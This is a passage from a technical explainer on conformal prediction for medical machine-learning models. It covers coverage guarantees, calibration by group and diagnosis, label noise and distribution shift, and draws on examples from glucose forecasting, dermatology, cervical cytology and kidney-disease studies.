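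For a clinic that wants to act on single answers, they recommend selective prediction with its own guarantee. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and a calibration procedure looks for a confidence cut-off above which the network's answers reach that accuracy, with a chosen probability such as 95%. A stricter cut-off leaves fewer cases from which to estimate accuracy. In their tests, the accuracy the procedure could guarantee rose at first as it rejected more cases, then fell once too few remained. On the lymph-node patches, it could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration patches than with 1,000.

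Prediction sets have another limit when there are only two labels. A nonempty set contains either one label or both, and a set with both gives a clinician no information. When Mehrtens and colleagues merged the seven skin diagnoses into benign and malignant, most sets at high stated rates contained both categories.

A hospital can detect uneven coverage if it has enough labelled cases. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend calculating coverage separately for each group of patients and reporting the lowest figure, then doing the same for each size of prediction set. The second check doesn't require the hospital to decide which groups matter, and it would reveal a classifier like B immediately. Small groups make both checks noisy. Among 50 patients with true coverage of 90%, the observed figure has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a result of 84% would not prove that anything was wrong.

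### Why no method can guarantee 90% for each individual

A patient might ask about coverage in smaller and smaller groups: women over 70, then women over 70 with diabetes, and finally patients with exactly her age, weight, blood results and scan. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower her blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the doctor could be wrong about every patient under 25 and still be right 95% of the time overall. With full conditional coverage, the doctor's statement to each patient would have a 95% chance of being true.

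Building on a lemma by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for almost every combination of measurements without assumptions about the data. Suppose a method had this guarantee after learning from a finite number of cases. When the chance of meeting a combination again exactly is zero, as with any measurement on a continuous scale, the method would have to give an infinitely long range for a numerical outcome at least 90% of the time. For a category, it would have to include each label, right or wrong, at least 90% of the time. With nine types of colon tissue, the average set would have to contain at least 8.1 labels.

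The reason is that the calibration data cannot rule out unusual glucose values among kinds of patients the hospital has never seen. If only one person in a million has measurements within some narrow range around a patient's, a calibration set of 1,000 cases will contain nobody from that range 99.9% of the time. These rare patients could have ordinary glucose values or wildly different ones, and if everyone else were unchanged, the method would almost always see the same data and give the same interval. Because the rare patients' values could be anything, an interval that guarantees them 90% coverage must contain nearly every possible value. Glucose has physical limits, so the interval need not be infinite, but its average length would be at least 90% of the possible range.

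One method has 90% coverage for every individual, but it is hardly better than the useless procedure described earlier. For any patient, it reports the entire range of values 90% of the time and an empty range the other 10%.

The proof does not rule out every approach. If a combination of features does recur, as with sex and age in whole years, the hospital can calibrate on past patients who share it. The hospital can also make assumptions about the data. Vovk cites work that obtains individual coverage with useful intervals by assuming a linear relation with bell-shaped errors, and Barber and colleagues cite methods that approach it as the data grow, provided that similar patients have similar outcomes. Conformalized quantile regression also approaches individual coverage if its quantile model becomes accurate enough. But the hospital cannot fully check these assumptions, and conformal prediction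 was meant to avoid the need for them.

Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to set a weaker requirement, with coverage of at least 1 − α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population instead of for each individual. A crude way to achieve this is to run an ordinary wrapper at a coverage rate of 1 − αδ. For 95% coverage in every subgroup of at least 10%, the rate is 1 − 0.05 × 0.1, or 99.5%. Only 0.5% of patients then fall outside their intervals. Even if all of them belonged to one subgroup containing 10% of patients, the miss rate in that subgroup would be 5%.

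Their main theorem is that no method can produce intervals that are meaningfully shorter on average than those of this crude solution. This is because "every subgroup" includes arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common, and no finite dataset can rule out that the misses are concentrated in one of them.

For 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of patients, such as the black patients in the skin-clinic example, the overall rate must again be 99.5%. A finite interval at that rate needs at least 199 calibration cases, instead of the nine needed at 90%. How much longer the interval becomes depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, it is 1.7 times as long as an ordinary 90% interval. If a few patients have very large errors, as often happens in medicine, it can be many times as long.

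### Separate calibration for groups and diagnoses

The hospital can get useful guarantees for groups of patients if it names the groups in advance. The simplest method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, is to calibrate each group separately. The hospital sorts its calibration cases into non-overlapping groups, finds the k-th smallest score in each group, and sets a new patient's margin using the score from her group. Vovk showed that coverage is then at least 90% in every group, under the same exchangeability condition as before.

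Suppose the pooled margin of 22 mg/dL covers 98% of fasting patients and 82% of those who have just eaten. Calibrating the groups separately might instead give margins of 13 mg/dL for fasting patients and 29 mg/dL for those who have just eaten. Both groups then have 90% coverage, but the patients who have just eaten get less useful intervals, more than twice as long as the fasting patients', because the model is still less accurate for them.

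The same idea works for diagnoses. The hospital knows a new patient's age but not her true diagnosis, so it cannot look up the right threshold directly. Instead, the wrapper tests each candidate diagnosis against the threshold for that diagnosis. Suppose the pooled threshold admits any diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.25, while the threshold calibrated on melanomas alone admits melanoma at 0.08 or above. If the model gives a lesion a 0.12 probability of melanoma, the lesion's set now includes melanoma. The sets will include melanoma for at least 90% of true melanomas, but more sets will also include it when the lesion is a mole.

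The stated rate can also differ between categories. Vovk's example is a spam filter, where losing a genuine email usually does more harm than letting spam through. A skin clinic could likewise require 99% coverage for melanoma and accept 85% for moles.

Every group needs its own calibration cases, and the table of spreads above applies to each group. Nine cases are enough for a finite 90% interval, but about 1,000 are needed to keep true coverage within roughly 2 percentage points of the target. Seven diagnoses, two sexes and four age bands make 56 groups. Finite intervals for all of them would require at least 504 cases, evenly distributed, and stable coverage would require about 56,000. Mehrtens and colleagues doubt that clinics can collect so many cases of rare conditions. They also ask whether a developer with such a dataset should use it to train a better classifier instead.

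### Groups that overlap

A patient can be over 70, diabetic and have recently eaten, all at the same time. Mondrian calibration would need a separate group for each combination of these features. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) avoids this by replacing the single threshold with a formula. The threshold might start at 12 mg/dL and rise by 9 for patients who have just eaten and by 4 for those over 70, so a patient in both groups would have a threshold of 25 mg/dL.

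The method finds these amounts by minimizing the lopsided penalty used in quantile regression. For a 90% target, the penalty is lowest when about 10% of the errors in each named group lie above the threshold. As in full conformal prediction, the fit also includes the new patient with each candidate outcome in turn, so the method's guarantee holds for a finite number of cases. Ordinary quantile regression on the same groups leaves the new patient out, and in simulations by Gibbs and colleagues its coverage fell noticeably short of the target when there were many groups relative to the number of cases.

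Coverage is at least 1 − α in every named group, even when the groups overlap. If the scores vary continuously, coverage also exceeds the target by no more than

number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share of the population).

With ten groups and 1,999 calibration cases, a group containing 10% of patients has coverage between 90% and 95%. For a group containing 2% of patients, the formula's upper limit is 25 points above 90%. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so this limit isn't useful, and the intervals may be much wider than necessary. A version that decides borderline cases at random gives exactly 90% coverage, but two identical patients could then receive different intervals.

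Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on public data by predicting the rate of violent crime in American communities from features such as income, age and racial composition. They used 650 communities for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing, and repeated the experiment over 200 random divisions of the data. Ordinary split conformal prediction had 90% coverage overall, but missed the target when they gave more weight to communities with a larger share of one racial group. Their method reached the target for all four racial groups they considered. It also correctly predicted that its coverage would still be too low in communities with many older residents and too high in wealthy ones.

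In a second test, a network had to identify from a microscope image which of 1,339 genetic treatments a cell had received. The images came from many experiments, and small differences in laboratory conditions made some experiments harder than others. The coverage of ordinary conformal sets varied widely between experiments. Gibbs and colleagues could not use the experiments as named groups, because a new image might not come with a record of its experiment, so they trained a simple classifier to guess the experiment from the image and used its probabilities in the threshold formula. Coverage was then close to 90% for every experiment and every cell type.

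In a simulation where no feature was related to the outcome, adding features made the intervals longer and increased the largest error in conditional coverage. Once the formula has more adjustable parameters than there are calibration cases, it can fit every score exactly, and the interval contains every possible value. Barber and colleagues had found a similar theoretical limit. They measured the richness of a family of groups by the largest number of patients that the groups could divide in every possible way. Useful intervals are possible when this number is small relative to the calibration set, but when it is more than about twice the number of calibration cases, the crude solution is again essentially the best available.

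The guarantee of Gibbs and colleagues is also an average over calibration sets. In their simulations, coverage stayed close to the target from one calibration set to the next, but they did not prove that it must. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes coverage for a single calibration set as an increasingly popular research topic. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound holds for most of the datasets a user might draw. The same paper describes methods like that of Gibbs and colleagues as partly avoiding the impossibility result.

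### A published claim of individual certainty

Medical papers sometimes describe conformal prediction as if it gave each patient a guarantee. This is the first misconception Jessica Hullman lists in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*. Her example is a *Nature Medicine* commentary that credited the method with "personalized measures of uncertainty". She also criticises sceptics who write as if conformal methods could offer only marginal coverage, ignoring calibration by group or class.

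*Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) is a recent study of skin-lesion diagnosis. It correctly describes the coverage guarantee as marginal, but then adds that the method "provides a confidence bound for each patient". Bhattacharyya and colleagues used 1,488 calibration images for a collection with eight diagnoses, and set the coverage rate at 80%.

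One of their examples shows how little the guarantee means for a single patient. She had a dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth, but her prediction set contained only basal cell carcinoma at 55%, squamous cell carcinoma at 21% and actinic keratosis at 21%. The 80% guarantee allows one miss in five overall, and it did not give her an 80% chance that her own set would include the right diagnosis. Dermatofibromas made up only 239 of the 23,254 images, or about 1%, so missing every one of them would have lowered overall coverage by only about one percentage point. Actual coverage for dermatofibroma was probably much better, since the classifier's first choice was right for 73% of them, but the marginal guarantee does not ensure it.

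Calibrating separately for each diagnosis would give a guarantee for dermatofibroma, but a weak one. If the calibration images had the same mix of diagnoses as the whole collection, only about 15 would be dermatofibromas. That is enough to set a finite threshold, but true coverage could differ from the target by many percentage points.

The percentages beside the labels are the classifier's own probabilities, which conformal prediction uses to build the set but does not correct. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call them "guarantees", and write that a high one, especially on a part of the body where that lesion is common, "can be safely considered as a correct diagnosis". The conformal guarantee does not support this claim, which would need a separate check of how often labels with such high percentages are correct.

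The claim is partly true, because the set is built from the patient's own image and a longer set usually means that the image was harder for the model to classify. A clinic could reasonably use set size to decide whose images a dermatologist should examine first. But set size does not measure coverage, so the study's comparisons of set size by sex and age cannot show that the sets are equally reliable across those groups. An accurate note beside the dermatofibroma result would have said that these sets contain the right diagnosis for about 80% of patients like those in the calibration collection as a whole, and that the rate for this patient's type of lesion was unknown.

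## What happens when the model or its labels are wrong?

When a model is wrong, its conformal intervals become wider but keep their 90% marginal coverage, as long as new patients are exchangeable with the calibration patients. When the labels are wrong, the intervals still cover 90% of the recorded labels, but their coverage of the true values can be higher or lower than 90%.

### A poor model pays in width

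Suppose the ward's glucose model were replaced with a program that ignores the patient and always forecasts the ward's average, 140 mg/dL. If glucose on the ward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40, then 90% of values lie within 66 mg/dL of the average. With plenty of calibration cases, the wrapper gives every patient an interval of 74 to 206. These intervals are three times as wide as the glucose model's, which needed a margin of only 22 for the same coverage. They also fail where the ward needs them, because they miss every patient with glucose below 70, about 4% of the total.

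Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, measured this cost in simulations. In one, the outcome was a weighted sum of features plus bell-curve noise, and there were 490 features but only 500 cases. Least squares, the standard way to estimate the weights, does badly with so few cases per feature. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, does much better. The table compares full conformal intervals with the conventional intervals from regression theory, at a 90% target:

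| Fitting method | Conformal coverage | Conformal length | Conventional coverage | Conventional length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 90.3% | 8.05 | 86.7% | 24.22 |
| Ridge regression | 90.3% | 3.35 | 100% | 23.84 |

The better fit cut the length of the conformal intervals by more than half, almost to the 3.29 that the noise alone would require, without changing coverage. In another simulation, the model assumed straight-line effects when the true ones were curved. With 100 cases and 10 features, conformal coverage was still 91.5%. Across a range of other models, Lei and colleagues found that coverage was always close to 90% and that interval length closely followed the models' errors on new cases. A hospital therefore has to check interval width, rather than marginal coverage, to detect a poor model.

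### When errors are larger for some patients

The nonconformity score can also be wrong for the data. The absolute error gives everyone the same margin, which suits the data only if errors are about equally large for everyone. Suppose the model's errors on a ward follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit for half the patients and 3 units for the other half. The common margin that gives 90% coverage overall is about 3.85 units. In the first half, hardly any error is that large, so coverage is nearly 100%. In the second half, 3.85 units is only 1.28 standard deviations, so coverage is about 80%, and nearly all the misses fall on these harder-to-predict patients.

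Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, give a more extreme example. They simulate two groups with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 and target 80% coverage, but the intervals cover 100% of one group and 60% of the other.

Dividing each error by its typical size for that kind of patient solves the problem if the sizes are right. The margins become 1.64 and 4.93 units, both halves have 90% coverage, and the average interval width falls from 7.7 to 6.6 units. Dewolf and colleagues prove that, for independent cases, this works for any groups defined by the patients' features, provided that the distribution of errors differs between patients only in scale. The distribution need not be a bell curve. The estimated sizes can also be wrong by a constant factor, because if the scaling model doubles every size, the calibration scores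 halve and the margins stay the same.

Only the ratio between the groups matters, then, and a scaling model can get that wrong. For the two halves of the ward, the results would be:

| Estimated ratio of error sizes | Margins | Coverage, first half | Coverage, second half | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 3.85 and 3.85 | 100% | 80% | 7.7 |
| 2 | 2.09 and 4.18 | 96% | 84% | 6.3 |
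| 3 (correct) | 1.64 and 4.93 | 90% | 90% | 6.6 |
| 6 | 1.31 and 7.84 | 81% | 99% | 9.2 |

Marginal coverage is 90% in every row. Underestimating the ratio leaves the erratic patients short of coverage, and overestimating it shifts the shortfall to the stable patients. A scaling model that confused the two groups would be worse than none, because coverage would still be 100% and 80% but the intervals would be twice as long as the unscaled ones. Comparing methods by average length would be misleading, since the shortest intervals in the table come from a ratio of 2, which is wrong and undercovers the erratic patients.

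Calibrating separately within bands of estimated error size guarantees coverage in each band, whatever the distribution of the errors. On this ward it would restore 90% coverage in both halves even with a ratio of 2 or 6, because the scaling model still separates the halves. Quantile scores also depend on how well a model has learned the spread.

### Why two labels leave little room

A slightly worse glucose model gives slightly wider intervals, but a prediction set for a binary diagnosis can only grow from one label to both, which makes it uninformative. Consider a classifier that is right 80% of the time and equally unsure about every patient. For 95% coverage, at least three-quarters of its sets must contain both labels, because 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 80% = 95%. A classifier that separates clear cases from doubtful ones can give fewer two-label sets, but how many fewer depends on how many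 cases are clear.

A very accurate classifier can produce the opposite problem, empty prediction sets. With the 1 − p(y) score, a probability cut-off above 0.5 never admits both labels, because their probabilities add up to 1, and it sometimes admits neither. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021), which combines conformal prediction with Bayesian models, reports that almost 19% of the conformal sets for a breast-cancer dataset were empty and none contained both labels. An empty set always misses the true label, so the wrapper's permitted errors included patients for whom the model had no confident answer.

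Krstajic (2020), in *A critical assessment of conformal prediction methods applied in binary classification settings*, objects to how drug-discovery researchers present such results. He points out that 950 sets with both labels and 50 empty sets are "95% valid" by the usual definition. A single cut-off on the 1 − p(y) score could not produce that mixture, but it could produce one as unhelpful as that of Mehrtens and colleagues' hypothetical classifier B, whose single-label sets were all wrong. Krstajic criticises one study for counting "both" as a correct classification in some of its comparisons, and a review for wrongly saying that the coverage guarantee limits false positives. He sees a possible benefit only where single-label sets are more accurate than a standard classifier's predictions.

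The error rate rises if clinicians set aside the uninformative sets and act on the rest, as they naturally would. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) notes that this must happen whenever someone discards full sets, because a set that lists every label can never miss the true one. *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (2026) gives an example with 30 images and three possible labels. Three of the 30 sets missed the true label, an error rate of 10%. Removing nine sets that listed all three labels left the same three misses among 21 sets, which raised the error rate to 14.3%.

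InfoSP, a 2025 procedure, controls the error rate among the informative sets it reports. On the same 30 images, it reported only 12 sets, one of which missed the true label. A clinic can therefore have a guarantee for the answers it acts on, but it gets fewer answers.

### The recorded label and the truth

A wrapper is calibrated on recorded outcomes, so its guarantee covers the outcome that would be recorded for the next patient, which is not necessarily the true one. The two differ little for blood glucose measured by a good laboratory. For a microscope image, the recorded label is often a majority vote among experts who disagreed. A prediction set can contain that label but omit diagnoses that some of the experts considered likely, or include diagnoses that none of them considered likely.

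Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) examined both faults in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, using 301 Pap smears from a hospital in rural Kenya. Software picked out suspicious areas as small square images, called tiles, and cytology experts with at least 16 years' experience labelled each one. The study used four classes: normal, low-grade lesion, high-grade lesion and artefact. The same four experts labelled each of the 438 test tiles, which came from 25 smears. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

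The researchers trained three neural networks and applied three wrappers to each. They first checked whether each set contained the majority label, as most studies do. Then they compared the whole set with all the labels the four experts had given. At a 95% target, the results across the three networks were:

| | 1 − p(y) score | Adaptive sets | Adaptive sets with a length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
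| Coverage of the majority label | 89–93% | 94–96% | 97–98% |
| Average number of labels | 1.6–1.9 | 2.1–2.3 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Share of a set's labels that an expert had chosen | 77–82% | 68–73% | 63–69% |
| Share of the experts' labels that the set contained | 68–72% | 75–77% | 78–79% |
| Sets identical to the experts' labels | 32–34% | 26–29% | 18–27% |

The sets with the best coverage contained the most labels that no expert had chosen. In the largest sets, these made up more than a third of the labels on average. Lowering the target to 90%, 85% or 80% removed some of them but also removed labels that experts had chosen. Across all settings, only about a third of the sets matched the experts' labels exactly. Sets often had the right number of labels but the wrong ones. For adaptive sets on one network, set size reflected the experts' disagreement for 93% of tiles, but only 29% of the sets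 contained the same labels the experts had chosen.

Hagos and colleagues conclude that coverage overstates performance, and that clinicians may wrongly assume every label in a set is meaningful. The warning is sound, but requiring the set to match the experts' list exactly is a stricter standard than conformal prediction guarantees. The guarantee limits how often the set omits the one recorded label, not how many extra labels it includes. Four other experts might also have produced a different list. Some extra labels probably come from weak models, since all three networks had trouble recognising low-grade lesions. The low coverage with the 1 − p(y) score may be due to a difference between the datasets, since high-grade lesions made up 9% of the test tiles but under 4% of the calibration tiles.

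### Calibrating on disagreement

A hospital can calibrate on the experts' disagreement instead of reducing it to a single label by vote. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) tested this on photographs of skin conditions with 419 possible diagnoses. Several dermatologists ranked the conditions they considered plausible for each case, and the researchers turned these rankings into weights that add up to 1. If the weights are 0.5 for eczema, 0.3 for psoriasis and 0.2 for a fungal infection, a prediction set containing eczema and psoriasis covers 80% of expert opinion.

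Calibrating on the diagnosis that experts weighted most heavily, with a coverage target of 73% to match the base model's accuracy, produced prediction sets that covered that diagnosis at the target rate but covered only 62% of expert opinion. The model also tends to give the experts' favoured diagnosis a high probability, so a threshold learned from these labels is too strict for the diagnoses they ranked second and third. In one case, the set left out melanoma even though the experts had listed it.

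Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws a label at random for each calibration case according to the experts' weights, repeats this ten times, and sets the threshold from all the draws. Average coverage of expert opinion rose to 73%, and the average set grew from 2.66 to 4.57 diagnoses. Repeated draws reuse the same patients, which breaks exchangeability, so the proven minimum coverage falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α. For a 73% target that is 46%, although coverage in the tests stayed close to 73%. A single draw per case keeps the full guarantee but makes the results depend more on chance. A further version recovers nearly the full guarantee by setting aside part of the calibration set.

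Stutz and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee coverage of a truth that nobody observes, so their guarantee applies to expert opinion and is only as good as the experts' labels. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) describes a case in which annotators systematically gave ambiguous galaxies the same label. The weights therefore showed agreement where there should have been doubt, and the prediction sets were slow to expand. In medicine, a later biopsy can sometimes expose such labelling errors, but astronomers have no equivalent check.

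### When wrong labels widen the sets, and when they don't

Random labelling mistakes often make a wrapper's prediction sets larger than they need to be. A randomly wrong label usually fits the model's prediction badly, so it produces a large score and raises the threshold. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this on photographs of everyday objects that about 50 people had labelled. They calibrated on one person's labels, which differed from the majority vote in about 5% of images. With a 90% target, the sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time.

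This result appears to contradict the dermatology one because the two studies calibrated and tested in opposite directions. Einbinder and colleagues calibrated on individual labels, which are more scattered than the vote, and tested on the vote, while Stutz and colleagues did the reverse. Coverage of the true labels holds when they tend to have lower scores than the recorded ones. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) states this condition in terms of the two distributions of scores.

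Random and systematic label errors also affect glucose intervals differently. Suppose the forecast errors follow a bell curve and a margin of 22 mg/dL on either side covers 90% of true values. If the ward calibrates against a finger-prick meter whose random errors have a standard deviation of 8 mg/dL, the margin grows to about 26 mg/dL, and coverage of true glucose rises to between 94% and 95%. Suppose instead that the meter has no random error but always reads 15 mg/dL too high, and the developers trained the model on its readings. The forecasts are also 15 mg/dL too high, so they agree with the meter and the margin stays at 22 mg/dL. The intervals cover 90% of the meter's readings but only about 70% of true glucose values. Nearly all the missed patients have glucose below their interval, which is the dangerous direction.

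Einbinder and colleagues also found in simulations that the effect depends on the type of label noise. Symmetric noise made intervals too wide. Noise that always pushed values upwards caused undercoverage when the model had trained on the noisy values, but not when it had trained on clean ones. Noise that pulled values towards the average also caused undercoverage. With ten classes and 5% of labels wrong, random mistakes raised coverage to around 94%, but recording rare classes as the most common one lowered it below the target.

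They conclude that users should generally feel safe with noisy labels. This seems too reassuring for medicine, since they note that annotators are likely to record rare abnormal cases as normal. They also prove that any kind of noise reduces coverage for at least one score.

Even purely random mistakes can reduce coverage when the sets are long. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives the turning point for a wrapper that updates its threshold after each case. If a share ε of labels is replaced by random draws from K classes, a random label falls inside a set in proportion to the set's size, so

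recorded coverage = (1 − ε) × true coverage + ε × average set size / K.

Suppose there are two classes, recorded coverage is 90% and ε is 10%. True coverage is 93.3% if the average set size is 1.2 labels and 89.4% if it is 1.9. True coverage falls below 90% only when the average exceeds K(1 − α), which is 1.8 labels here, so most sets would have to contain both labels.

A hospital that knows at most 5% of its labels are wrong can aim for 95% coverage of the recorded labels, which guarantees at least 90% coverage of the true ones, whatever the pattern of mistakes. When the mistakes are random, this extra margin is unnecessary because the prediction sets are already too large. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) avoids this excess by adjusting the threshold to the pattern of mistakes. In *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise*, Penso and Goldberger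 (2024) estimate what the scores would have been with clean labels. On medical images, their method produced much smaller sets than earlier methods while keeping the required coverage.

The correction for label noise uses the noise level as an input, and a wrong value can make the intervals too wide or too narrow. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) tested this for numerical outcomes. With the correct noise level, the corrected intervals were almost as short as those from clean labels. They stayed too wide when the assumed level was too low, and an assumed level that was too high shortened them so much that coverage fell below the target. A hospital can estimate the noise level by checking a sample of its labels against a better standard, such as biopsy results for skin lesions or laboratory measurements for glucose.

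## What happens to coverage when the data change?

When new cases differ from the calibration cases, coverage can fall, rise or stay the same. The wrapper keeps its old threshold, so coverage becomes the share of new cases whose nonconformity scores are at or below it. In published tests with a 90% target, coverage ranged from about 90% at hospitals absent from the model's training data to 12% for sales orders placed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

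### Where the proof breaks

On the ward with 19 calibration cases, the 90% guarantee holds because the new patient's error is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, and only the top two lie outside the interval. If the ward starts to use a faster-acting insulin and the model's errors grow, the new patient's error has more than a 2 in 20 chance of being among the two largest, so coverage falls below 90%. The ward can't detect this drop from the 19 old errors, because they predate the new insulin.

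*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) writes the new coverage as F(q), where q is the old threshold and F(q) is the share of new cases with scores no larger than q. Suppose the glucose model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and a margin of 22 mg/dL covers 90% of patients. The same margin would then give these results:

| Change in the model's errors | Coverage |
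|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Spread grows by half | 73% |
| Every forecast becomes 15 mg/dL too high | 70% |
| Spread shrinks by a quarter | 97% |

A change in the data affects coverage only by changing the scores. If a hospital ward renumbers its beds and the model does not use bed numbers, the intervals stay the same.

The model can also cause the data to change. When nurses act on a forecast of low glucose, they prevent some of the lows, so errors measured before the model came into use no longer apply. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) analyses this kind of feedback. The coverage guarantee holds again if the hospital calibrates on cases collected after the final model is in use and people keep responding to the model in the same way.

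### A limit on the loss

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023) proved in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* that coverage cannot fall by more than the total variation distance between the old and new data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

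The simplest case has independent calibration patients from one population and a new patient from another. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes the limit for this case, which amounts to:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − d_TV(calibration scores, new scores)

If the total variation distance between the calibration scores and the new scores is 0.15, we can pair the two populations so that 85% of new scores equal their paired calibration score. The other 15% can take any value, and at worst each one turns a covered case into a missed one. A 90% interval therefore keeps at least 75% coverage.

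The general version lets every calibration case come from a different population:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ))

Here Z is the list of calibration cases followed by the new case, Zⁱ is the same list with the i-th calibration case and the new case swapped, and R converts a list of cases into a list of errors. In ordinary conformal prediction, each weight w̃ᵢ is 1/(n + 1), as *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* notes. Under exchangeability, a swap changes no probabilities, so every distance is zero and the guarantee is the full 90%. If the cases are independent, and half of them come from before a change and half from after it, only the older half adds to the possible loss of coverage.

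The limit describes the worst case, and the real loss of coverage is often smaller. Suppose 55% of calibration errors are below 10 mg/dL, 35% are between 10 and 22, and 10% are above 22. On the new ward the shares are 35%, 55% and 10%. The distance between the two sets of shares is 0.20, so the formula allows coverage to fall to 70%. Coverage stays at 90%, because the share of errors above 22 is the same. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives a limit that is never looser and often tighter, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the shares of scores below each cut-off.

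A hospital can't use either distance as an early warning. The scores depend on true outcomes, so the hospital would need labelled patients from the new population, and it could then count how many of their outcomes fall outside the intervals. The theorem is more useful as reassurance that a slight change in the scores can cause only a slight loss of coverage.

### When only the mix of patients changes

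Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, while cases with a given outcome look the same as before. Suppose a wrapper's prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 94% of benign lesions and 74% of malignant ones. At a clinic where 20% of lesions are malignant, overall coverage is

0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 74% = 90%.

At a cancer centre where 60% are malignant, it is

0.4 × 94% + 0.6 × 74% = 82%.

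The share of patients whose prediction set omits the right diagnosis has almost doubled, from 10% to 18%, although the model, the threshold and the appearance of each type of lesion are unchanged. In a screening programme where only 5% of lesions are malignant, the same wrapper would have 93% coverage.

Under pure label shift, overall coverage lies between the lowest and highest rates for the individual diagnoses, here 74% and 94%. A hospital that knows these rates can predict the effect of a new patient mix before it moves the model. If it has calibrated each diagnosis separately, the rates are about equal and the mix has little effect on overall coverage. The total variation limit is less precise. If the distance between benign and malignant scores is 0.5, the distance between the two clinics is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20, so the limit allows coverage to fall by up to 20 points, although the actual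 loss is 8.

The same arithmetic applies to covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation of outcome to input stays the same. The ward's pooled margin covered 98% of fasting patients and 82% of those who had just eaten, which averages to 90% when the two groups are equal in size. If the ward starts to run the model mainly at mealtimes, so that 80% of patients have just eaten, coverage falls to about 85%.

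No such range applies when the relation between inputs and outcome changes, for example because a new drug alters how glucose responds to a meal. Coverage can then drop in every group at once.

### A kidney-disease model moved from India to Boston

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports the steepest fall in coverage among these clinical studies. Eniolade used a public dataset of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, to build five classifiers that detect chronic kidney disease, with 279 patients for training, 60 for calibration and 61 for testing. Coverage on the test patients ranged from 80% to 98%, against a target of 90%. When Eniolade applied the wrappers unchanged to 97 patients from a Boston hospital, whose records form a small demonstration extract of the MIMIC-IV database, coverage fell to between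 21% and 25%.

The two populations were barely comparable. In the Indian dataset, 62.5% of patients had kidney disease, compared with 23.7% in Boston. Seven of the 24 features, including appetite and urine sugar, were missing from the Boston records, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian patients. All five models had ranked every sick patient above every healthy one in the Indian test set, but their rankings in Boston were close to chance.

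Eniolade lists the lower prevalence among the causes of the models' poor calibration in Boston, but prevalence alone cannot explain the loss of coverage. Naive Bayes, one of the five classifiers, missed one patient among the 61, so it covered about 97% of patients with the disease and 100% of those without. Any mix of such patients would give at least 97% coverage, but its coverage in Boston was 25%. The scores must therefore have changed within the two groups, and the missing features are an obvious possible cause. Logistic regression gave every Boston patient a single label and covered 23.7% of them, which is exactly the share with kidney disease and the same coverage as a model that called everyone diseased.

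Eniolade calls the comparison a stress test and says it does not estimate performance in any real clinic, but it shows that a wrapper can fail without any visible sign. About three-quarters of logistic regression's single labels were wrong, and a clinician would have read them as confident answers. XGBoost, another of the models, produced empty sets for more than half the Boston patients, which would at least have prompted someone to ask what was wrong.

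### Studies in which coverage held, or nearly held

Coverage has sometimes changed little when a model was used at new hospitals. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* describes a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis will die. With a 90% target, coverage was 89.5% for patients from the hospital system that supplied the training data, and 88.2% for about 10,400 patients in eICU, a database from many US hospitals. The model was less accurate on the eICU patients, with the error rate of its single predictions rising from 34.6% to 43.8%. But it was also less certain about them, so the share of prediction sets containing both labels grew from 29.4% to 38.6%, which made up for most of the lost accuracy.

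Prediction sets don't always grow enough to maintain coverage. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, a wrapper for skin photographs had 90.4% coverage on images from its own source but 84.2% on images from a different collection, even though the average set grew from 1.56 to 1.89 labels. The researchers calibrated each diagnosis separately, so a different mix of diagnoses is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lesions with the same diagnosis probably also differed between the collections in ways that affected the model's output. Coverage for Mehrtens and colleagues' tissue classifier also fell short at two new clinics.

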